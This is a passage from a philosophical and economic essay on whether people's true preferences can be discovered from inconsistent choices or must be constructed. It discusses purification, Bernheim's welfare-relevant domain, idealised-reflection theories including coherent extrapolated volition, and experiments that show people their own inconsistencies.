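| Situation 1 | Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain | Gamble 2: 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | Gamble 3: 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | Gamble 4: 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4, and no expected-utility function fits both choices, as in Allais's own version. Expected utility theory allows choosing Gambles 1 and 3, or Gambles 2 and 4, but gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

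Savage initially preferred Gambles 1 and 4, which was embarrassing because this pattern violates axioms he had proposed. He then imagined drawing one of a hundred tickets. In each situation, the two gambles pay the same on 89 of the tickets, so he ignored those and asked whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He decided he would not, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and said he had corrected an error.

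Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage's decision, but they doubt that he discovered which preference had been wrong all along. He had added a third choice to the two that conflicted, and he trusted his reaction to it more than his other reactions. He could instead have kept his preference for Gamble 4 and given up his preference for Gamble 1. Whether other people would revise their choices as he did is an empirical question, but even if they all did, we would need a reason to treat the revised choice as what they had really preferred before.

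Asking which choice makes people happier may not help either, because most data on happiness come from people's own judgements, which also depend on context. When people assess their lives as a whole, they give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. The woman might therefore rate the importance of sweet food differently at ten in the morning than at four in the afternoon.

Infante and colleagues concede that some choices are clearly mistakes. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, and when the tariffs are complicated, consumers often fail to choose the cheapest. It seems reasonable to assume that these consumers want to pay less for the same energy. We can then rank the tariffs by price alone, and identify the mistake without knowing much about what a buyer thinks. We have no comparable way to rank an apple and a Mars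 bar, or a mug and five dollars.

### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

To purify preferences in these harder cases, economists have to assume that correct reasoning would produce a consistent ranking. Infante and colleagues argue that this amounts to imagining an *inner rational agent*, who knows what she wants and reasons perfectly, inside a psychological shell that limits her information, introduces errors in calculation and prevents her decisions from being carried out. On this view, economists who purify preferences are trying to work out what the inner agent wants from choices distorted by the shell.

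Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, that by the inner agent they mean an assumed capacity to form consistent judgements by reasoning without error, and that they don't accuse economists of believing in a literal little person. They object that economists assume this capacity without explaining how it works. Kahneman had made a similar point, that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Joe, a customer in the cafeteria, takes whatever is at the front because prominent food gets more of his attention. Calling one distribution of attention correct and another mistaken adds nothing to this explanation.

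Even if *dual process* theories are right that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slower, reflective one, it doesn't follow that the slower system is an inner agent with consistent preferences. Psychologists who hold these theories generally think that the automatic system evolved first, and that the reflective system developed later and helps when the automatic one runs into difficulty. A system that evolved to help with decisions need not be able to make all of them on its own, so it need not contain a complete ranking of snacks.

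Infante and colleagues also ask what perfect reasoning would do for Joe. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but exactly the same feelings as Joe. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If a formula existed for weighing these against each other, he could apply it perfectly, but nobody has given a reason to think one exists.

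Suppose that his reasoning does not settle which item to choose. Like Joe, he still feels inclined to take whichever is at the front, and he would break no rule of good reasoning by doing so. His choices could then depend on the display even though he never makes a mistake.

A person can avoid money pumps without having a consistent ranking. For example, someone who refuses every exchange can't lose money by trading in circles, yet what she ends up with depends entirely on what she had at the start. So money pumps don't show that a fully rational person must settle on one ranking and keep to it. Perhaps rationality requires this for another reason, but even if SuperReasoner had to choose a ranking arbitrarily, we would have no reason to attribute that ranking to Joe.

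Perfect reasoning may give Joe, who chooses inconsistently between fruit and cake, a preference that he never had. This removes the usual reason for believing that he has a latent preference between them, namely that his inconsistent choices must result from errors, though it doesn't prove that he has none.

The same problem affects the correction for the unconscious patient. People who choose Gambles 1 and 4 behave as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities. But the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and they would presumably repeat them correctly if asked. Infante and colleagues argue that expected utility theory roughly predicts which gambles people choose but doesn't accurately describe how they reason. A choice that departs from the theory therefore needn't result from a reasoning error.

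The doctor still has to act. Infante and colleagues would allow her to use the formula if she regards it as *regularisation*, or adjusting inconsistent data to fit a model she finds useful. They compare this with an economist who assigns every job seeker one home address, although some have two homes and some have none. The economist needn't claim that people with two homes really live in only one. Likewise, the doctor can build a consistent set of preferences for her patient without claiming that the patient already had them. Because she is constructing these preferences rather than discovering them, she would have to justify her rules by something other than their accuracy.

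### Hausman's reply

Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what someone would prefer without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is good evidence that Joe cares more about them than about the pleasure of sweets, and therefore has a latent preference for fruit. The evidence consists of ordinary facts that Joe can confirm or dispute.

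Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also thinks that life's small pleasures matter. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but believes that people can be too rigid about them. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But in the cafeteria he is hungry, and if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit.

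Regret could therefore count against either choice, depending on when we ask Joe. We could ask him which situation best represents his true self, but his answer might also depend on whether he is hungry or looking in the mirror.

I think the rejoinder succeeds against the general method but not against every use of it. If Joe regrets the cake in the cafeteria, at the mirror and a week later, and never regrets the fruit, then Hausman's conclusion is reasonable. But economists mostly want purification for cases where people's judgements vary with the context.

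*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) offers another answer to Joe's case, based on preferences that express a person's values and on *resolute choice*, or choosing according to one's plans. If Joe has committed himself to eating healthily, we have a reason to side with his plan when he is hungry. But according to the article, such preferences don't apply to every choice, and the Joe who thinks there is also a place for spontaneity may have no plan that covers this cake.

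### Coherence without an inner agent

Later defenders of purification distinguish two kinds of rationality. *Procedural* rationality depends on how someone arrives at her attitudes, for example by reasoning correctly, while *structural* rationality depends only on whether those attitudes fit together. Someone who intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires eating fruit, and intends to have cake instead is structurally irrational, however she came to hold those attitudes. She could become structurally rational by thinking it through, or because a friend pointed out the conflict.

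*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) uses this distinction to answer the objection about inner agents. The theories it defends require preferences to be reasonably well informed and consistent, whatever psychological process produced them. We can check whether a set of preferences meets these conditions without assuming that some part of the person already holds those preferences. On a structural account, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were changed just enough to fit together.

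This avoids the inner agent but makes the answer less certain. The woman can restore consistency by ordering fruit, or by giving up her intention to stay healthy and enjoying the cake. Each requires changing one intention, so it's not obvious which is the smaller change. We could choose between them by noting that good health usually benefits people. That may well be a sensible way to decide what to give her, but it relies on what we know about people in general, not on her preferences.

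Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that economists sometimes treat purified, or latent, preferences as actual states of mind and sometimes as what a person would prefer in better circumstances. If they are actual states of mind, anyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement. That is hard to believe of people who choose Gambles 1 and 4 and see nothing wrong with those choices.

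If latent preferences are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. In Thoma's example, someone who knew everything in every library would have no desire to read, but this wouldn't show that she has no interest in reading now, when she lacks that knowledge. Fumagalli answers that informed and consistent preferences still tend to serve people better than ill-informed and inconsistent ones. That is a good reason to care about them when measuring welfare, but a weaker reason to call them the preferences the person had all along.

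### Constructed or discovered through practice

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others argue that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade accept this and propose what they call a building code for eliciting preferences, to help people construct them well. The economist Charles Plott holds instead that people have stable preferences but have to discover them through practice and feedback. He attributes the inconsistencies in experiments mostly to inexperience.

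Preference reversal is one reason to favour construction. In a typical case, people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely large one when they value each separately. Choosing and pricing both seem fair ways to find out which option someone prefers. Infante and colleagues use such reversals to argue against Hausman's suggestion that experimenters could elicit preferences in an unbiased setting. They argue that choosing and pricing involve different mental operations, and that we don't know which, if either, reveals the true preference.

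The price people are willing to pay can also depend on numbers that have nothing to do with the goods. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various items for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

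The students were much more consistent in how they ranked goods. For example, nearly all offered more for the better of two wines. This suggests that they preferred some goods to others but had no definite prices in mind. Later experiments have often found smaller effects of arbitrary prices, and some have found little or none, so the gap between $16 and $56 is probably larger than usual.

The best evidence for Plott's view comes from a repeat of the coffee mug experiment. In 2005 he and Kathryn Zeiler trained people in the procedure, gave them paid practice rounds and kept their decisions anonymous, and found no significant tendency for sellers to ask for more than buyers offered. This suggests that much of the original gap arose because people misunderstood the task, for example by asking for a high price out of habit when selling. But when Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden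 later used a similar procedure, they still found a gap for lotteries, though no significant one for mugs.

Practice therefore seems to remove some inconsistencies but not others. It is most likely to help when people are unfamiliar with the goods or the procedure, and when they can tell afterwards that they chose badly. The snack experiment doesn't fit this description, since the workers had presumably been eating apples and Mars bars for years. Even when practice makes someone's choices consistent, it may do so by giving her a new preference. It would be better evidence of discovery if people who learned in different ways ended up with the same preference.

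The economist Douglas Bernheim accepts that people form overall preferences only when they need them, but thinks they build them from more basic attitudes to each option's features. The woman may have no stored ranking of fruit and cake but still care about her health and enjoy sugar. Thoma argues that an economist can respect these basic desires even if they don't determine a complete ranking.

### Excluding only demonstrable mistakes

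Bernheim's own proposal, which he first developed with Antonio Rangel, requires less knowledge of the mind than purification does. It separates the objects someone chooses between from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect her choice but that the economist treats as irrelevant to her welfare. In the cafeteria, the fruit and cake are objects, and their positions on the counter are ancillary conditions. The economist excludes choices that rest on mistakes and looks for agreement among the rest, which Bernheim calls the *welfare-relevant domain*.

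One option is *unambiguously* better for someone than another if, in this domain, she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice between them changes with the ancillary conditions, the economist does not judge which is better for her.

Bernheim excludes a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen something else if she had understood them. If the woman orders cake because she misread the label and thought it was a fruit salad, her order doesn't count. Her order does count if she misread the label but would have ordered the cake anyway. An afternoon order also counts if she was tired but fully aware of what she was ordering.

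How much indeterminacy this leaves depends on the case:

| Case | Choices that Bernheim's tests exclude | What the remaining choices establish |
|---|---|---|
| Energy tariffs | Choosing the dearer tariff because of a misread price | The cheaper tariff is better |
| Coffee mug, for someone who values it at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling | None | The mug is better than $3 and worse than $8, with no ranking for sums between $3.12 and $7.12 |
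| Snacks, for someone who switches with the hour | None | No ranking of the apple and the Mars bar |
| Savage's gambles, for someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 | None | Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 is better than Gamble 3 |

The mug example shows that the indeterminacy can be limited and still matter. If a policy takes away this person's mug and pays her $8, she is better off, and if it pays her $3, she is worse off. If it pays her $5, the economist can't tell which she is. The gambles raise a different problem. The two choices are between different pairs of options, so they never contradict each other directly, and Bernheim's method accepts both. But no expected-utility function fits both together, so a machine that needs such a function as its objective would have to get it from another source.

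Collecting more data can also make the ranking less complete. Suppose the woman always chooses fruit over a plain biscuit, until one day she is offered both with the smell of baking in the room and takes the biscuit. Unless we can exclude that choice as a mistake or decide that the smell is part of what she is choosing, we can no longer rank fruit above the biscuit. Each new ancillary condition can remove rankings, but it can't restore one that earlier choices made ambiguous.

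In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel suggested reducing the indeterminacy by letting an economist exclude choices made when someone's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her intentions was impaired. If afternoon tiredness counts as an impairment, only the morning orders remain, and fruit is better for her. But this brings back the original question of whether tiredness distorts her judgement or just changes what she wants.

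Infante and colleagues regard the approach as similar to purification, because it ranks two options only when someone's remaining choices between them agree in every context. Thoma defends it by arguing that the woman's changing orders needn't include a mistake. On Thoma's interpretation, they suggest that the woman's desires for health and pleasure are too imprecise to determine which snack is better for her, and that she may reasonably choose differently at different hours. The economist's incomplete ranking then reflects those desires accurately.

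This seems to me the most plausible reading of the snack orders, although she may still have a definite preference that her orders don't reveal. Thoma also notes that excluding mistakes lets a policymaker override someone's choice of means to serve her ends, which is still paternalism. People may want others to respect their choices even when they choose badly.

Even Bernheim's modest method needs normative assumptions, because somebody has to decide that the time of day is irrelevant to the woman's welfare and that "fruit" and "fruit, ordered in the morning" are the same option. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists should state these value judgments openly, since there is no consensus on how to infer welfare when choices conflict. They also warn that an economist who decides in advance what is good for people may stop basing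 her account of their welfare on the people themselves.

If the woman's afternoon orders count, Bernheim's method leaves fruit and cake unranked, but the caterer still has to deliver one of them next week. She might agree to a rule for these cases, for example that her most recent order stands. The caterer could follow that rule without believing that order reveals what she wanted all along.

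## Defining true preferences by ideal reflection

Even if the woman's actual choices leave fruit and cake unranked, there may still be one she would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them carefully. On a popular view in philosophy, that is the one she really values more.

This is probably the strongest form of discovery, because it doesn't require the woman to have a consistent ranking now. There could be a fact about what she would want after careful reflection even if she never does any, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Discovering her utility function would then mean predicting the preferences she would end up with.

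### From Brandt to coherent extrapolated volition

Theories of this kind define a person's true preferences as some of the attitudes she would have if she were improved in certain ways. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two options for a person is the one she would prefer if fully acquainted with both. Sobel says its later supporters include the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton and the economist John Harsanyi. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed something similar as the goal of a future AI.

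| Version | Starting person | Improvements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | A person with her present desires | She considers the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly | The desires that survive or arise |
| Harsanyi | A person with her present preferences | She has all the relevant facts, reasons with great care and is in a good state of mind for choosing | The preferences she would then have |
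| Railton | A person in her actual circumstances | She has full and vivid information about herself and her situation, and makes no errors of reasoning | What the improved self would want the actual self to want |
| Yudkowsky | Humanity as a whole | People know more, think faster, become more like the people they wish they were, and develop together | The wishes on which the extrapolations agree |

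Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy". Suppose the woman wants cake partly because her parents used to give it to her as a reward. Vivid reminders of what cake does for her now might weaken the desire. If they don't, Brandt counts the desire as rational.

Harsanyi contrasted a person's true preferences with her *manifest* ones, which show in her behaviour and may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He also required a suitable state of mind, so the woman's afternoon orders might not count, because she is hungry at four o'clock. But someone has to decide which states of mind are suitable before they can find out what she truly prefers.

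Thoma raised the problem that someone who knew everything in every library would have no desire to read. Railton's version deals with this by asking what the informed person would want her *uninformed* self to want. The informed person can have no use for books and still want her uninformed self to read them.

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and wants to help Fred will not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew better.

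In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred claims that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. This goes well beyond correcting a belief about a box, because it favors one of Fred's desires over another.

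Extrapolation can also go wrong, and Yudkowsky describes three ways to measure how badly:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. The woman's volition has spread if there is a 30% chance that she would want cake, depending on details nobody can know.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would complain about whichever snack she got.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her. She would readily accept a short-distance result, but she would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

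Yudkowsky intended his proposal as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure for finding out what procedure people would want instead, and not as a final definition of value. A summary on the forum LessWrong describes the proposal as the source of the AI's utility function. But Yudkowsky notes that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, so any such function would fit people somewhat imperfectly.

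### Why people trust their better-informed selves

People often make mistakes by their own standards. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who wants to drink what is in a glass until he learns that it is poison. He also wants to see a man hanged, until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases, the later desire seems obviously better.

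Information can also create desires. Sobel imagines someone who has no wish to eat pineapple because he has never tasted it, but who would love it if he tried it. If we considered only his present desires, we would have to conclude that eating pineapple would not benefit him.

People also defer to better-informed versions of themselves in ordinary life, as when they sleep on a decision or ask a local with similar tastes where to eat. As Sobel points out, a person would be strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires would not be her own. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, also quotes Railton's similar view that what is good for someone has to appeal to her, at least if she is rational and aware, and that any other conception of her good would be "intolerably alienated".

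These everyday cases vary more than they first appear to. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) lists eight examples of people who seem to be mistaken about what they value. He argues that only one of them, a man devoted to a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, is simply wrong about how to get what he wants. Another person feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail but wishes she didn't. A third would rather buy a piano than pay to save several lives, but would change his mind if he imagined those lives more vividly. New facts alone can't correct these last two. We also have to decide that the wish to be kind outranks the sadism, and that vivid imagination improves a judgement rather than just changing it.

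Reflection may also leave a person with very odd preferences. Philosophers have imagined someone who still wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and someone who doesn't mind the prospect of future agony. These cases are a problem for the view that idealised preferences determine what is good for a person. They are less of a problem if we only want to know what the person prefers, since he may well prefer a life of counting grass.

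### Too many lives for one head

The woman can easily get to know two snacks, but a full-information account of her whole good seems to require that she get to know all the lives she could lead, which would be much harder. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind such accounts as a bird's-eye view, from which one person could take in the points of view she would have in each of her possible lives, and doubts that anyone could have such a view.

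But some experiences change what later ones are like for a person. Sobel gives the example of someone comparing all the first kisses she might have had. After several of them, she can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. Murphy (1999) quotes a related argument Sobel made in 1994, that the limitations we remove by giving people full information help shape how they value things.

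We could imagine erasing her memory after each life, so that she would experience every first kiss as her first. But at the end, she would have to compare lives she couldn't remember. We could give her a written record of each, but full acquaintance was supposed to be better than reading about a life.

According to Sobel, other subjectivists assess each possible life separately, by how far it satisfies the desires the person has in it and how strong those desires are, so nobody has to experience all the lives at once. However, we still need a common scale for the strength of desires in very different lives. If she would be calm as a gardener and excitable as an actress, we would have to decide whether her strongest wish as a gardener counts for as much as her strongest wish as an actress.

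So the objection seems to succeed against a complete ranking of every life a person could lead. It is much weaker for limited choices, where she can get to know the options without becoming someone else. Sobel himself still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available.

Even a mind that could hold all the relevant information might be too different from hers to have any authority over her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, for reasons that today's Carlsmith can't understand. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but his counterpart tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He has no obvious way to tell whether his counterpart has learned something wonderful or has turned into an alien.

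Rosati also questions the authority of informed selves. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu reports her argument that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so don't let her properly ask what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals for herself can count among those motives. Yudkowsky also includes such ideals when he asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Including ideals helps if they agree with each other. But if the woman wants to be disciplined and also wants to be spontaneous, including both ideals gives her two improved selves.

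Yudkowsky handles strange results by trusting our future selves less the more distant they are from us. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we could understand. Yudkowsky would not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he would stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the paper, he says that such a rule might not belong in the initial dynamic. It still seems a sensible precaution, but somebody has to choose how quickly trust should fall with distance.

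### Whether subjectivists have a reason to idealise

In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch argued that subjectivists, who base value on a person's own attitudes, have no good reason to prefer her idealised attitudes to her actual ones. He compared idealisation to maintaining a watch. We replace the battery so that the watch shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we wouldn't have that reason to replace the battery, because the watch would always be right.

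Similarly, if we want the woman to be rested and well informed because that makes her a better judge of which snack is good for her, we assume that there is already a right answer, which subjectivists deny. Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. Actual desires are their natural starting point but often give implausible answers, such as that a man who mistakes petrol for gin has reason to drink it. Idealised desires give better answers, but choosing them for that reason looks ad hoc.

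Sobel replies that there is an independent fact for idealisation to get right, but it concerns what the options are like, not how valuable they are. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might let her clean her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tastes them, without having any view about which flavour she ought to like best. The aim is to give her what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". A desire based on a false idea of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option as it really is, so subjectivists can sensibly give more authority to desires based on accurate ideas.

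Sobel adds that a philosopher who wanted to rig the answers would be unlikely to choose full information, since nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want. Enoch exempts *revisionary* subjectivists, who admit that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts and propose to replace it with something that doesn't.

Sobel's reply seems to succeed, but it justifies less idealisation than most of these theories use. It supports giving the woman an accurate idea of each snack, but not obviously Harsanyi's requirement that she be in a suitable state of mind, or Yudkowsky's removal of hatred from Fred. Accurate information would also change little in the snack case, because she already knows what fruit and cake taste like. At most, it would correct a bad guess about how hungry she will be next week.

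In his later paper, Sobel requires idealisation to be *procedural*, meaning that it must not assume that some things are more worthy of desire than others. He notes that this isn't enough, because favouring the desires a person has on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat, would also be procedural. A good procedure should reveal what she genuinely cares about. This requirement rules out those examples, but it may leave several procedures that give different results.

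### Fruit and cake under two idealisations

Suppose we idealise the woman in two ways. In the *quiet-morning* method, she knows all the facts about both snacks, including exactly how each tastes to her when she is hungry, and decides after breakfast with plenty of time. In the *hungry-afternoon* method, she has the same facts and as much time, but decides at four o'clock, when she is about as hungry as she will be when the snack arrives.

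Imagine that fruit scores 8 for health and 4 for pleasure, while cake scores 3 for health and 9 for pleasure. Both methods get these scores right. If w is the weight she gives to health, and the rest of the weight goes to pleasure, then:

fruit = 8w + 4(1 − w) and cake = 3w + 9(1 − w)

Fruit and cake score equally when the weight on health, w, is 0.5. In the quiet morning, she gives health a weight of 0.7, so fruit scores 6.8 and cake 4.8. In the hungry afternoon, she gives it 0.3, so cake scores 7.2 and fruit 5.2. She is not mistaken about the snacks either time.

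More information won't help, because both versions of her already have all of it. SuperReasoner was in the same position. Carlsmith observes that anyone who thinks facts alone can't determine what we should want shouldn't expect having all the facts to determine it either.

If the only correct weight for health is the one she would give it on reflection, we can't call 0.3 a distortion until we decide which reflection counts. This is a problem for the common view that the quiet morning is better because hunger seems to distort judgement. Her approval of the quiet-morning method after using it doesn't settle the matter, since she would also approve of the hungry-afternoon method after using that one. Carlsmith warns that a procedure can far too easily win approval from the person it produces. For example, someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips might say the brainwashing had shown them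 the truth.

The order in which she learns things can also change the result. Suppose she starts at w = 0.5 and hears one argument for health and one for pleasure. Each argument moves w halfway towards the extreme it supports, 1 for health or 0 for pleasure. If she hears the argument for health first, w rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, and she chooses cake. If she hears the argument for pleasure first, w falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, and she chooses fruit.

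Even if careful reflection includes going back over the arguments, her preference in this example would still depend on their order. She would end up swinging between one third and two thirds, wanting whichever snack the most recent argument favoured. If she gave both arguments equal weight however recently she had heard them, the order would stop mattering, and she would end up at exactly 0.5, with no preference. But we would then have changed how she reflects, and we would have to defend that change. Real people may be less suggestible, and experiments would have to measure how much their reflection depends on order.

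Sometimes it isn't clear which experiences should count as learning. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who discovers that a certain novel turns most of its readers into egoists, and that it would do the same to him. The novel contains no false statements or logical errors. After reading it, he would think it had opened his eyes, but now he thinks it would corrupt him. A requirement of full information might force him to read it, even though his present values would be a good reason not to.

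### Too many ideal selves

The number of ideal selves grows with larger decisions. The woman might wonder whether to leave her office job. One fully informed version of her opens a bakery, and another trains as a nurse. Both are consistent and make no errors, but each would find the other's life a waste. Over an informed life, some of her desires can develop while others fade, so she may have a different ideal self for each reasonable way this could happen.

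Perhaps we should trust the ideal self closest to who she is now. This would avoid replacing her with a stranger, but we could measure closeness in several ways. For example, the baker might keep more of her present desires, while the nurse keeps the strongest ones. Giving her present desires so much authority is also odd, since their faults were the reason to idealise them.

Alternatively, her ideal selves could vote. Voting would probably produce an answer most of the time, although different methods can choose different winners. The result might also mean little to her. If the bakery won because her ideal selves supported it for contradictory reasons, she could see the result and reasonably still feel no inclination to bake.

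A more appealing solution is to let the actual woman choose which ideal self to trust. People do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a promotion because they don't want to become the person who would be good at the job. She is ignorant and sometimes irrational, but this matters less if she chooses only among selves who are neither. Her choice also keeps the result connected to what motivates her now.

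But letting her choose which self to trust works only if she would make the same choice whenever we asked. She might choose her quiet-morning self at ten in the morning and her hungry self at four in the afternoon. Even if her choice is stable, she may have given that self authority by choosing it, rather than discovered that it had authority all along.

### Choosing whom to listen to

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by asking where the right procedure could come from. Facts about the world don't seem to settle which procedure is right, since they don't determine whether a cool hour is better than a hot one. The woman could choose according to her present attitudes, but these may conflict, and she could be wrong about which procedure to use. If she instead asks which procedure she would choose after idealisation, she first needs to know which idealisation to use, which is the question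 she was trying to answer.

Adding more checks doesn't solve her problem. Suppose we define her values as whatever ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years, provided that another ten copies approve every step. We could just as well have used a hundred copies or a million years. In practice, we might stop anywhere that seemed better than guessing. But if the result is to *define* what is valuable for her, we need a reason to stop at one point rather than another. Carlsmith compares the search for such a reason to a game of naming the largest number.

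If what the woman should do is whatever she would do with full information, her ideal self also has a problem. She already has full information, so this definition tells her nothing, and she still has to make up her mind. Yudkowsky, who is often read as offering a way to look up humanity's values, makes much the same point. He doubts that there is a grand theory of morality for everyone to find, so he expects that people will have to find the answer by making the decision. He argues that if people have no method except consulting their volitions, their volitions won't contain an answer either.

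Carlsmith concludes that a person can choose to give various hypothetical selves different degrees of authority, but can't always defer to them. He still finds them useful. For example, he imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives clearly. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. If it built a civilisation of ghosts and its values became incomprehensible, he would have to decide how far to follow it.

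Once somebody specifies a method completely, including the order of the arguments and the point at which reflection stops, it may well be a fact that the woman would choose fruit, and an observer could be wrong about it. But nothing we have found about her determines that the quiet-morning method has more authority than the hungry-afternoon one. If an AI system picks the quiet-morning method and reports that she really prefers fruit, it has constructed part of her utility function and presented it as a discovery.

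### When convergence would rescue discovery

The choice of method would matter much less if many methods gave the same answer. Yudkowsky leaves open whether different reasonable definitions of volition would all lead to roughly the same endpoint or to different ones, each endorsed by its own standards.

Agreement would be good evidence of a real preference only if the methods differed in ways that could plausibly change the result, such as the time of day, the order of the arguments or how vividly the woman imagined things. The methods also must not have been picked for the answers they gave, and the agreement would have to come from something about her. If every method included the same very persuasive advertisement, all her ideal selves might want cake, and we would learn more about the advertisement than about her. Carlsmith raises an extreme version of this worry, in which any mind that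 acquires full information meets some idea that takes it over.

These conditions still depend on a judgement about which methods count as thinking and which as tampering. But if the answer were fruit in the morning and the afternoon, in either order, and with or without the doubtful methods, that judgement would not affect it. It would then be reasonable to say that she really prefers fruit, even though she orders cake at four o'clock.

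Carlsmith thinks that even if every way of idealizing a person led to the same values, those values wouldn't bind that person. A friend of his was upset that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow such a self. That seems right, but it concerns what the friend should do with the discovery. If every fair way of thinking would turn him into someone like Voldemort, that would be an unwelcome fact about him, and he would have good reason to want to know it.

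Partial agreement is more likely than complete agreement, and it is still useful. Carlsmith doubts that many of his ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly confident that it would be a mistake. We could keep only the rankings on which all the reasonable methods agree, much as Bernheim keeps only those on which a person's choices agree. The resulting ranking would be incomplete, and we would again have to construct the rest.

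Yudkowsky's proposal is cautious about such gaps. Where people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable, the AI should leave their options open, and if the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely. This is a good rule for a machine that could otherwise do great damage, but a caterer who followed it would deliver no food next week, which neither of the woman's ideal selves would want.

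## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Researchers can't observe the woman's ideal self reflecting, but they can show real people two of their own choices that conflict and ask what they want to do about the conflict. This is the closest anyone has come to testing *endorsement on reflection*, which means accepting a preference after considering the reasons for it and its consequences.

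The results are relevant to both approaches. If people who are shown their conflicting choices often call one a mistake, that is some evidence that they had a consistent preference all along. If they had no such preference, anyone constructing a utility function for them still needs to know which corrections they would accept.

### Arguing with the participants

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business executives to make a series of choices and then read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory. After about half an hour of discussion, he let them revise their choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most of the choices fitted the principles either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have steered the executives without meaning to.

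Slovic and Tversky left out the discussion in 1974. In one of their experiments, participants read an argument for each of two opposing choices in an Allais problem and in a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, where some of the odds are unknown. They then made their choices and rated the arguments. Participants found the argument against independence more convincing in both problems. Yet most chose as independence requires in the Allais problem, so it is hard to say which view they endorsed.

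Other experiments of this kind gave mixed results. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson asked people to rate 20 rules for making decisions. People typically gave higher ratings to rules that conflict with expected utility theory, but their choices often contradicted their ratings. A 2017 experiment taught people about independence and two rules that conflict with it. Among those who understood all three, the largest group still made the choices that Allais described. This is evidence against the view that such choices come only from confusion.

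Arguments are a clumsy tool because one may be better written than another, and nobody knows how to make two equally persuasive. Mongin (2019) still recommends that decision theorists return to experiments from the 1970s that recorded people's reasons for their choices, since those reasons may help show whether the choices were rational.

### Showing people both choices

Without presenting any arguments, Benjamin and his colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. These choices determined how much money the students would have available to spend each year from age 65.

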